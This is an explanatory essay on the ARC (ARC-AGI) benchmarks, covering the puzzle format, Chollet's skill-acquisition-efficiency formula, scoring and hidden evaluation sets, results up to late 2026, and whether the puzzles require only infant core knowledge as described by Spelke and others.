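# Do ARC puzzles measure the ability to combine core knowledge on new problems?

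## What ARC puzzles look like and how systems now score

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series as ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In the original test, each puzzle gives a few worked examples of an unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new case.

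The puzzles contain no words, and solving them takes no schooling. Chollet wanted them to rest on a few basic ideas that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The difficulty should then lie in combining those ideas into a rule the solver has not met before, and a high score should indicate that ability. For about five years AI systems made little progress, which raised the question of what their failures meant. By November 2026 the best systems scored at or near the top of all three versions of the test, so it is now just as important to know what a success means.

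### A puzzle, cell by cell

An ARC puzzle consists of coloured grids with up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Each cell has one of ten colours, and black is usually the background. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, typically about three, each consisting of an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver then gets a test input and has to produce the output grid.

Here is one demonstration pair from a small invented puzzle, where 0 stands for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green.

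```
Input              Output
1 1 1 0 0 0        2 2 2 0 0 0
1 1 1 0 0 0        2 2 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 3 0        0 0 0 0 3 0
0 2 0 0 3 3        0 2 0 0 3 3
0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In the input, a block of blue cells two rows high and three columns wide is in the top left corner. Three green cells form an L on the right, and there is a single red cell near the bottom. In the output, the blue block has turned red and the rest of the grid is unchanged.

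One pair fits many rules. Blue might always turn red, or whatever is in the top left corner might change colour. Suppose a second pair has an input with five rows and seven columns. A blue square of four cells fills the top left corner, a yellow bar of five cells runs down the right edge, and two grey cells lie side by side in the bottom row. In the output, the yellow bar has turned grey and the blue square is still blue, which rules out both guesses. The puzzle author's intended rule is to recolour the largest object with the colour of the smallest, which fits both pairs.

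Other rules also fit these pairs. In both, the largest object is also the longest, so a solver could conclude that the longest object changes colour. A good test input gives a different answer under each rule. Suppose it has seven rows and seven columns, with a green square of nine cells at the top, a line of five light blue cells below it, and one magenta cell in the bottom right corner. Under the intended rule, the square turns magenta and the other 40 cells stay the same. A solver using the length rule would recolour the line and get the puzzle wrong.

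The solver has two attempts to produce the correct grid. In each, it has to choose the right height and width and get every cell right, so an attempt with 48 of the 49 cells correct gets no credit. The standard ARC score, output-grid accuracy, is the share of puzzles for which the solver produces exactly the right grid. The solver does not have to state its rule, so it can get full marks with a rule the puzzle's author never thought of, as long as the rule produces the same grid.

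### What the solver brings to the puzzle

To solve the invented puzzle, a solver must already know that six touching blue cells are one thing and that things can differ in size. A prior is knowledge or a built-in assumption that a solver has before seeing a task.

Priors matter to Chollet because he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for the priors and experience it uses. Experience here means the information the system picks up about the task itself. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's overview of the tests, explains that both must be counted because developers with unlimited priors or training data can supply a system with skill, which makes its score a poor measure of how well it generalises. At the extreme, a program with a stored answer to every puzzle would score 100% without having worked anything out.

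A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs puzzles that both can approach with about the same priors. Chollet based ARC's priors on core knowledge, a small set of ideas about objects, agents, number and space. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke hold that these ideas are innate or learned very early, though how much is innate remains in dispute. Core knowledge does not include language. ARC Prize points out that a test in written English would disadvantage people who don't know English and systems that haven't been trained on a lot of English text.

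Chollet sorted the priors for ARC under four headings. The first, objects, covers the idea that cells that touch or share a colour can form one thing, which keeps its identity when it moves and can bump into other things. Goal-directedness covers patterns that look like purposeful action, such as a line that goes around obstacles to reach a target. Number covers counting, comparing and sorting small quantities, and simple addition and subtraction. Geometry and topology include lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, copying, and the difference between inside and outside. The invented puzzle requires both objects and number, because the solver has to pick out the objects before comparing their sizes.

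### Public and hidden puzzles

ARC Prize publishes some of its puzzles and keeps others hidden, which guards against two problems. If a puzzle and its solution are on the internet, they can end up in a language model's training data, and the model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Developers can also tune a system to public puzzles, even unintentionally, until it does well on those and badly on anything else.

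ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page describes four sets of puzzles in the second version of the test. The training set has 1,000 public puzzles, from very easy to very hard, which developers may use as they like. The public, semi-private and private evaluation sets have 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize matched these three sets for difficulty, using trials with people and existing AI systems, and expects a system's scores on them to differ by less than one percentage point. A system that does much better on the public evaluation set than on a hidden one has probably overfitted, meaning it has adapted to the particular puzzles its developers could see.

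ARC Prize has separate semi-private and private sets because commercial models usually run on their developers' own servers, so it cannot test them without sending the puzzles there. It tests these models on the semi-private set, which the public cannot look up but which has passed through the developers' systems. The scores on its leaderboard come from this set. It reserves the private set for the final ranking of its yearly contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where entries run offline and no outside company receives the puzzles.

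ARC Prize also tests people to make sure that the puzzles can be solved without special training. The evidence for the first version is thin. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, reports that two people took the private puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. For the second version, ARC Prize brought in more than 400 members of the public in San Diego. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, not that an ordinary person would solve them all.

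### The three versions

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, before today's large language models, and has puzzles like the invented one above. According to ARC Prize, basic language models grew 50,000-fold in scale over five years but made little progress on the test until late 2024, when developers began to use methods that let a system adapt while working on a puzzle. Models that answered without long reasoning still did badly in 2025. ARC Prize recorded 5.5% for Grok 3 and 4.4% for Llama 4 Maverick.

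ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize announced in March 2025, keeps the same format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. Several rules may apply at once and affect one another, a rule may change with its context, or a shape may serve as a symbol, for instance when the pattern inside it determines what happens elsewhere. ARC Prize also removed puzzles that brute-force search had solved, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations until one fits. Starting with this version, ARC Prize has reported the cost of each result alongside the score, because such a search could in principle solve any ARC puzzle given enough time.

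ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

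### Scores in November 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize added to its results page on 17 November 2026, has the highest scores there on all three versions. The table compares them with early scores. For ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the early scores date from each version's launch or the months after it. For ARC-AGI-1, the earliest score in ARC Prize's list of announcements is a record of 39% from June 2024, almost five years after the test appeared. The launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from The Decoder, an AI news site.

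| Version | Launch | Early score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 39% (record in June 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4, mid-2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% (all leading models) | 100% |

GPT-6.2 is only slightly ahead of its rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 98.5%, 94.2% and 99.09% on the three versions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.72%. All three models have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, so that version can no longer be used to rank the leaders. That score is about as high as the two human testers', though they worked on a different hidden set. The differences among smaller models are still large. The newest entry, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines, dates from 20 November and scored 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

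Scores on ARC-AGI-3, including the 100%, depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize describes its two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6.2 reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the latest contest results. The best score with the Standard harness was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2. That score is the better one for judging progress since July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, because the July score also came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came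 from a harness, not the model*.

Systems in the offline contest now also score highly on the static puzzles. ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December, and Faisal reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. The best entry a year earlier scored 24.03%. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the main prize. No outside developer had received the puzzles used to test these systems, and the best system came within five percentage points of GPT-6.2. A system can therefore score highly on ARC-AGI-2 without having seen the hidden puzzles, although every team could practise on the 1,000 public ones.

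## The argument that a score measures composition of core priors

Practice on similar puzzles matters because, as Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can raise a program's skill with training data as well as with built-in knowledge. Chess is his example of built-in knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers thought that playing chess well took the full range of human reasoning, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with methods that were useful only for chess and similar board games. Chess skill is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game using abilities that also serve other purposes, but not in a program whose designers worked out how it should play.

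To show how data can produce skill, Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game with good moves for them. In each new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, though it would hardly generalise at all. He saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

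A test of intelligence therefore has to control for priors and experience, which is why Chollet's definition counts both.

### The formula

Chollet used algorithmic information theory to make that definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, precise. The theory measures the information in an object s by H(s), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given r as input, so it is small if r already contains most of the information in s.

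His measure of a system's intelligence, for tasks with a fixed pass mark, is:

```
I = Avg over T of [ ω · θ · Σ over C of ( p · GD / (P + E) ) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope |
| T | One task in the scope |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | The value the tester places on reaching that level, which also puts different tasks on one scale |
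| C | A curriculum: the situations, responses and feedback that make up the system's training on the task. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ |
| p | The probability of that curriculum |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: how far the test goes beyond the training |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system has at the start |
| E | Experience: how much relevant new information it receives in training |

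The last three quantities all refer to S, the shortest program that reaches θ on the task:

```
GD = H(S | training solution, initial system) / H(S)
P  = [ H(S) − H(S | initial system) ] / H(S)
E  = Σ over steps of [ H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data) ] / H(S)
```

The "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. GD is the share of S missing from this program and the initial system combined. If the training solution also passes the test, GD is zero.

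Chollet illustrates the difficulty with points on a line. Suppose −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 is also true, that rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly.

P is the share of S that the initial system already contains. Irrelevant knowledge hardly affects it. E is the sum, over all training steps, of the relevant information that each step offers and the system does not yet have. A repeated example counts again only if the system did not learn from it the first time, so E can be far above 1 for a slow learner.

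Extra data and built-in knowledge can both raise a system's skill, but they lower I through different parts of the formula. Extra data raises E if the system absorbs it slowly. Built-in knowledge raises P, but P cannot exceed 1, so this has a limited effect on the denominator. It mainly lowers GD, which can be no higher than about 1 − P, because anything the system knew at the start no longer adds to the difficulty. A system that starts with the whole solution has a GD of zero and therefore an intelligence of zero on that task.

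### The same score from different amounts of practice

Suppose systems A and B both score 80% on a hidden set of puzzles, A after 1,000 practice puzzles and B after 10 million. To simplify the calculation, we treat solving such puzzles as a single task with θ = 0.8 and ω = 1, and we give each system one possible curriculum, so p = 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Let S be 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for each. Both also have a GD of 0.5. Each practice puzzle offers an average of 0.8 relevant bits that the system does not yet have. System A retains all of them and collects the missing 800 bits after 1,000 puzzles, which makes its E 0.8. System B retains only one ten-thousandth of what each puzzle offers, so it needs 10 million puzzles to collect the same 800 bits. Those puzzles offer 8 million bits in total, which makes its E 8,000.

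| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice puzzles | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Score | 80% | 80% |
| GD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P + E | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 | 0.2 + 8,000 = 8,000.2 |
| I = 0.8 × GD / (P + E) | 0.4 | about 0.00005 |

By this measure, A is about 8,000 times as intelligent as B. Giving both systems the same GD probably favours B, since 10 million puzzles would cover more of the test and leave less to generalise. Repetition doesn't add to E, however, so if B had learned everything it needed from its first 1,000 puzzles and the rest had only repeated it, its E would also be 0.8 and the two systems would tie.

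Real systems with very different training also reach similar scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network, trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, that scored 44% on the public evaluation set. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model trained on vastly more data, scored 41.8% on the semi-private set at its medium setting, according to ARC Prize. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but a reader could not infer the difference in training from the scores alone.

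Nobody can calculate I for either system. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can compute H in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed margin. GD also depends on the programming language. If every program is a million bits longer in a second language, a GD of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, so the same task goes from almost no difficulty to almost the maximum. Gurevich still finds skill-acquisition efficiency a useful idea and thinks it does not need the formula.

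Another objection, from *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), is that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant learning rate. The formula does not strictly need that assumption, because it uses the total experience required to reach a fixed level of skill. But the ranking of systems can depend on the level chosen. One system might need less experience than another to reach 60% but more to reach 90%. For skills with no natural endpoint, the choice of level is somewhat arbitrary.

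### What the published score and cost leave out

Since no one can calculate priors and experience, Chollet tried to design the test so that they would be about equal across test takers. He limited the puzzles to core knowledge, kept some of them hidden, and made each one unique. People wrote most of them by hand, because if a program had generated them, anyone who worked out that program could produce unlimited practice puzzles.

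If these controls work, all solvers have similar values of P and E, so a higher score indicates greater efficiency, but it may not if the controls fail. The published score is only the skill reached, which is 80% for both systems in the invented example. Chollet wrote that comparing the highest skill two systems can reach does not compare their intelligence. He also advised against using such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Today's language models have learned from enormous amounts of text and code, so by that standard their scores cannot be fairly compared with people's.

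ARC Prize also reports the cost of each result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the relationship between score and cost as a key measure of efficiency. ARC Prize (2025) chose cost because it is the easiest way to compare people and machines.

Measuring cost does identify systems that reach a score by using huge amounts of computation during the test. ARC Prize reports that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000, 100 times as much. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the test, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than 1,000-fold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet's definition.

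However, the formula in that definition measures how efficiently a system uses information and leaves out running costs. Chollet listed the efficient use of computation, time and energy as alternatives that others might add to the definition. Much of the information a system uses may reach it in training, before the test starts. Vakde's 67 cents cover all of his system's training, but the price of a run on a commercial model does not show how many similar puzzles the model practised on. Systems A and B could cost the same per puzzle once their training was over.

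Even the comparison with people depends on which costs are counted. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize gave a human cost of $17 per puzzle, based on what it paid participants, but thought $2 to $5 was closer to the true limit. For ARC-AGI-3, it calculated a fee of $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Electricity equal to the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less.

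The ARC-AGI-3 score comes closer to the formula because it depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize describes this as a measure of how much experience with a game the player needed. The score still leaves out everything the player learned before the game began.

### Weaknesses that Chollet listed in 2019

Chollet called ARC a work in progress and listed five weaknesses. One was that he had not quantified the generalization difficulty of any puzzle, so his ratio lacked a numerator as well as a denominator. He planned to estimate this difficulty from how well people did on the puzzles.

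Chollet also had no evidence that the test was valid, by which he meant that scores predicted performance on anything else. He proposed large studies of people and, once AI systems could solve the puzzles, studies of how useful those systems were for other work. The same doubt applies to his definition. When Gurevich brought it up with the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

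A third concern was that there were only 1,000 puzzles, some with overlapping ideas, so a program might solve them through shortcuts that required no intelligence. Chollet expected public contests to expose such shortcuts quickly, and the first one did. In 2020 the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force program search. ARC Prize later concluded that this method might solve nearly half of the private set. It also identified a risk that was not on the 2019 list. Four contests had used the same 100 private puzzles and given entrants about 10,000 scores, and entrants could learn a little about the puzzles from each score.

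The format was another weakness, because each answer is marked only right or wrong and the solver cannot test its ideas along the way. Chollet suggested letting the solver request new inputs, propose outputs and receive feedback until it was reliably correct. The solver's score would be the amount of feedback it needed, which is much closer to the E in his formula. Even this format would cover only one period of learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026), which builds a long stream of tasks from ARC, points out that ARC does not test whether a system retains a skill or gets better at related tasks later.

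The last weakness was that Chollet was unsure whether his puzzles captured core knowledge correctly, given the dispute over which priors are innate.

Even without these weaknesses, solving ARC would not amount to general intelligence in Chollet's sense. He distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation can handle new cases of a familiar task, such as finding cats in new photographs. A system with broad generalisation can handle a category of related tasks, including situations its developers did not foresee, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks in many domains, and he reserves the term "general intelligence" for this. He designed ARC to measure broad generalisation.

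Chollet suggested that a system with human-level skill at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called the idea highly speculative and said it might turn out as badly as the earlier hopes for chess. Part of his evidence was that people's results on similar intelligence tests predict their success at other mental tasks. His own chess example weakens this evidence, because a machine may get the same result by a different method.

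*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. This is a stronger objection to the test than to the formula, whose scope can include any task. In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize did not claim that the model had general intelligence. It noted that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. It is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can create new ideas, according to Faisal, with a launch planned for early 2027.

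### Five premises

A more modest claim is that an ARC score measures how well a system can compose core knowledge on new problems. In 2019 Chollet came closest to this claim when he sketched a possible solver that would store core knowledge as small pieces of code and recombine them for each puzzle. Composition became an explicit aim with ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize designed to test "the ability to combine known rules or concepts in novel ways".

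Inferring this ability from a score depends on five premises. The invented puzzle with the blue block illustrates what each premise contributes. Its intended rule is to recolour the largest object with the colour of the smallest.

1. The puzzles need only core knowledge. This links the score to core knowledge in particular. If the puzzle used an arrow to mark the object to recolour, a solver might fail only because it did not know what arrows mean.

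2. Solving the puzzles requires composing that knowledge. This links the score to combining ideas, as opposed to recognising one familiar operation. Here the solver has to find the objects, compare their sizes, and transfer a colour from the smallest to the largest. With the same parts in a different arrangement, the smallest object would take the colour of the largest, and the output would be different.

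3. The composition is new to the system. This allows the inference from a correct answer to a rule built on the fly. A system that had practised on thousands of recolouring puzzles might only need to recognise which kind it was looking at.

4. A correct grid shows that the system found the intended rule. Any conclusion about the system's rule depends on this premise. A system with the length rule, for example, gets full marks whenever the longest object is also the largest.

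5. A wrong grid shows that the system could not find the rule. This allows the inference from a failure to a missing ability. A system might work out the rule and still get one of the 49 cells wrong.

Core knowledge and composition matter for every score because they determine what the puzzles test. A score of 98% shows that a system can combine core knowledge on new problems only if the compositions were new to it and it used the intended rules. It got too few grids wrong for the cause of those errors to matter much. For a system that scores 5%, the main question is why it got the other 95% wrong. Earlier practice can't explain those failures, since having seen similar puzzles should make them easier.

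Whether a composition is new depends on the system as well as the puzzle. The same puzzle can be new to a program from 2019 and familiar to a model from 2026, so evidence of novelty for one system does not necessarily apply to another.

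## Whether the puzzles need only core knowledge

Chollet's ARC puzzles, which test adults and machines, use categories from core knowledge, a theory about infants. Infants' knowledge of objects, number and space is narrower than the names of those categories suggest.

### What infants expect of objects

Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, proposed that people build their later skills and beliefs on a small number of separate systems. They thought the evidence supported four such systems, for objects, for agents and their goals, for number, and for places and their geometry. They presented the theory as an alternative to two older views of the mind, that people have a single learning system that copes with anything and that evolution has given them a large collection of special-purpose devices.

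Each system has its own principles and limits. The object system represents objects as holding together, moving along unbroken paths and affecting one another only by contact. In infants it can track only about three objects at once. Monkeys and human adults have similar limits, which suggests that the same system operates in several species and throughout life. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her 2022 book, Spelke (2024) places such systems between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously but concern things that nobody can see directly, such as whether an untouched object is solid.

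Infants cannot report what they expect, so experimenters often time how long infants look at a display. An infant who has tired of one display tends to look longer at the next if it seems new or surprising. Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method with four-month-olds. They showed each infant a rod with a block in front of its middle, so that only the two ends were visible. Once the infant's looking time had fallen, they removed the block and alternated between showing a whole rod and two short rods with a gap between them. If the infant had taken the original for a single rod, the two short rods should have seemed new.

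Infants who had seen the two ends of the rod move back and forth together treated them as parts of one rod. Those who had seen a still rod looked equally long at both displays, so they had apparently not assumed that it was either whole or broken.

Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested ten-month-olds with a toy duck and a child's shoe. The duck came out from one side of a screen and went back, then the shoe came out from the other side, and the infants never saw both at once. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different but did not use the difference to work out how many objects there were. In a related experiment with two screens separated by a visible gap, infants did expect two objects. Infants keep track of objects by where and how the objects move, and much less by what they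 look like.

ARC relies far more on appearance, because its grids are still and a solver often has to identify an object by its shape or colour. Chollet's list of core knowledge includes the assumption that an object persists when another covers part of it, but four-month-olds showed no sign of assuming this about an object that did not move. Older children and adults do much better. Some of the knowledge of objects that Chollet counts as core may therefore develop only after the first months of life.

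### Innate or learned early

In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) calls a system innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it applies to. Important evidence of innateness comes from studies showing that newborns and newly hatched chicks can keep track of objects that move out of view.

In her response, Spelke answers 25 commentaries, which disagreed with her from both sides. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, find the six innate systems in her book "too confining". Duval, in *Is there only one innate modular system for spatial navigation?*, argues for further innate modules, using navigation as his case. By Spelke's count, nine commentators wanted more systems, including a system for liquids and other substances.

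In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution and so does not explain how it develops. Adolph and Schmuckler think she draws rich conclusions from "lean" looking times. Spelke replies that experiments in which infants reach for objects agree with the looking-time results. She adds that the knowledge she attributes to infants is abstract but not rich, as the duck and the shoe show.

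For ARC, it matters little whether a prior comes from evolution or from the first year of life, as long as everyone who takes the test has it. The number of core knowledge systems matters more, because the premise that the puzzles need only core knowledge depends on a list of what counts, and psychologists have not settled on one.

### The psychologists' list and ARC's

The psychologists' list has grown since 2007. Spelke (2013) named five domains, separating the places people move through from geometrical forms, and her 2022 book has six. ARC's list has changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third version, adds a heading for "basic physics" and has none for number.

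| List | Domains |
|---|---|
| Spelke and Kinzler, 2007 | Objects, agents, number, space; possibly social partners |
| Spelke, 2013 | Objects, agents, number, places, geometrical forms |
| Spelke, 2022 book | Objects, agents, number, places, geometry, social beings |
| Chollet, 2019 | Objects, goal-directedness, number, geometry and topology |
| ARC Prize Foundation, 2026 | Objects, agents, geometry and topology, basic physics |

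A test can leave out some core knowledge systems without weakening the premise. ARC does not use knowledge of social partners, and Chollet thought that even goal-directedness might be helpful but not strictly necessary. The premise is weakened only if the puzzles require something that core knowledge does not provide.

Number is the clearest case. ARC puzzles use quantities up to about ten, and some depend on the exact quantity, but the core number system is approximate. In one experiment, newborns matched sets of 4 or 12 objects to the right number of spoken syllables, but not sets of 4 or 8. Spelke and Kinzler report that six-month-olds need a ratio of about 2 to 1 to tell two quantities apart, while adults need between 1.15 and 1.3 to 1. Eight is only 1.14 times seven, so even an adult could not reliably tell seven cells from eight with this system alone. People can see exactly how many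 objects there are up to about three. Beyond that, they have to count, which is a learned skill, or use a method that avoids counting, such as lining up two rows cell by cell.

ARC's geometry does not fit well with core knowledge of places, which concerns the surroundings a person moves through. Disoriented toddlers, for example, find a hidden toy by using the shape of the room and ignore a brightly coloured wall. ARC's rotations, reflections and changes of scale apply to small figures on a page. They fit better with the system for geometrical forms that Spelke added later, which covers when two figures match or differ only in size. There is less evidence for this system, which Spelke describes as the least studied of the six.

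"Basic physics" in ARC-AGI-3 means gravity, momentum and bouncing. In 2019 Chollet included some elementary physics under objects, but only that things hold together, persist and interact by contact. Gravity and momentum go beyond the three principles Spelke and Kinzler gave for objects, but they may still be close to what infants know. The cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum have proposed that infants predict events with something like the physics engine of a video game, which uses approximate Newtonian mechanics. However, a player also has to take the bottom of the screen as "down", which is a habit of reading pictures.

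### What counts as an object

Even the concept of an object, the most basic item on ARC's list of core knowledge, is hard to define. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes the core knowledge that ARC requires as "enormously open-ended", because a solver may need the context to recognise something as an object. Here is a small invented grid, in which 3 stands for green and 1 for blue.

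```
3 3 0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0 0 0
0 0 3 3 0 0
0 0 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
1 1 1 1 1 1
```

If cells must share a side to belong to the same object, there are two green squares of four cells each, and the blue bar, with six cells, is the largest object. If touching at a corner is enough, the green cells form one object of eight. A rule about the largest object would give a different output for the same grid.

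Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, built a solver to address this problem. Its parser turns a grid into objects and relations, its program changes them, and a third part draws the result as a new grid. The solver searches for all three together, so it can define objects differently for each puzzle. It can also either count an enclosed hole as a separate object or not.

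The solver that Chollet sketched in 2019 would need one programming language for all ARC puzzles. He expected this language to be difficult to write because he defined the possible puzzles only as anything that pairs of grids can express using core knowledge alone. By that definition, every ARC puzzle needs only core knowledge, but the puzzles people actually wrote may not all fit the definition.

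I would not count the open-endedness itself against the premise, since the demonstration pairs usually show which reading is right.

In ARC puzzles, "objects" covers many ways to divide up a picture, and a solver with more practice at this has an advantage.

### Two puzzles checked against the list

Two public puzzles, whose rules Favole and colleagues summarise, show how much the required knowledge can vary. The first, 0ca9ddb6, is an easy ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle with nine-by-nine grids. Every red cell gains yellow neighbours at its corners, and every blue cell gains orange neighbours along its sides. In the fragments below, 2 is red, 4 yellow, 1 blue and 7 orange.

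```
Red cell              Blue cell
Input     Output      Input     Output
0 0 0     4 0 4       0 0 0     0 7 0
0 2 0     0 2 0       0 1 0     7 1 7
0 0 0     4 0 4       0 0 0     0 7 0
```

The solver has to see each coloured cell as an object on an empty background, tell corners from sides, and copy the same arrangement around every cell of a given colour. It does not need to count, because filling every corner produces four yellow cells. These steps fit ARC's headings of objects and geometry.

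Two less obvious assumptions are that black means empty, which Moskvichev and colleagues describe as a human convention in their own ARC-style puzzles, and that things of the same colour behave alike. Neither requires schooling, and the demonstration pairs make both easy to guess, so this puzzle comes close to needing only core knowledge.

The second puzzle, e3721c99, is harder and comes from the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. Part of the grid is a legend whose blocks pair colours with numbers of holes. Each grey shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour that the legend gives for its number of holes, or vanishes, presumably because the legend has no entry for that number.

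| Step | Idea needed | Is it core knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shapes and the legend blocks | Objects on a background | Yes, broadly |
| Find the holes | Inside and outside | On ARC's list, under topology |
| Count the holes in each shape | Exact number, counted separately for each shape | Only partly |
| Use the legend as a key | One thing stands for a rule about others | Not on either list |
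| Match shapes to legend blocks | Same number despite a different form | On ARC's list, under number |
| Recolour or remove each shape | An object can change colour or disappear | Partly; removal goes against persistence |

Counting the holes is harder than it looks because the solver has to keep each shape in mind as one object while treating its holes as a set. According to Spelke, infants can represent objects or quantities but not both at once, and the core number system cannot represent groups within groups. If there are more than about three holes, the solver also has to count exactly.

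The legend is the bigger problem for the premise. Spelke notes that young children find pictures, toy cars, maps and graphs harder to use as symbols than words, unless someone explains them in language. Some diagrams may be easier. Spelke and Kinzler cite research that found that Munduruku children and adults in the Amazon, with little or no schooling, could use geometric information in pictures. But a map resembles the place it shows, whereas the legend in this puzzle arbitrarily links a colour to a number of holes.

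### Conventions and the designers' replies

ARC puzzles also rely on other habits that adults may not notice they have learned. One is denoising, or removing stray cells to restore a clean figure. Chollet treats this as object persistence, reasoning that an object continues to exist despite noise. But knowing that objects persist is not enough to identify which cells are noise, because the same scattered cells could be the objects that matter in another puzzle.

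Continuing a pattern raises a similar question. Spelke describes experiments by Lin and Dillon in which people saw two connected line segments. People joined the segments up when the experimenters called them an incomplete object, but extended them when the experimenters called them an incomplete path or pattern. In ARC, the demonstration pairs have to provide the information that those descriptions gave.

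The designers mainly reply that they leave out anything whose meaning comes from outside the puzzle. Chollet ruled out learned symbols such as arrows. The ARC Prize Foundation also bans letters, numerals, recognisable pictures of things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go" from ARC-AGI-3. This is a fair defence of the legend's contents, since the grid shows which colour goes with which hole count, but a weaker defence of using a legend at all, since most adults have seen maps and charts where one corner explains the rest.

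Trials with people cannot show whether the puzzles need only core knowledge. The members of the public who solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in San Diego had the ordinary knowledge of adults in a modern city. Their success shows that such knowledge is enough to solve the puzzles, but not that core knowledge alone would be. Testing adults who have rarely seen charts would be more informative.

Another reply is that a system without the priors can learn them from the public training set. Chollet saw the set mainly as a way for developers to check their systems and for people to take a mock test, though he added that it could also familiarise an algorithm with core knowledge. Vakde's small network, which had only practice puzzles to learn from, supports the idea. But a convention that a system learns from practice puzzles counts as experience under Chollet's formula, even if it makes the comparison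 with people fairer.

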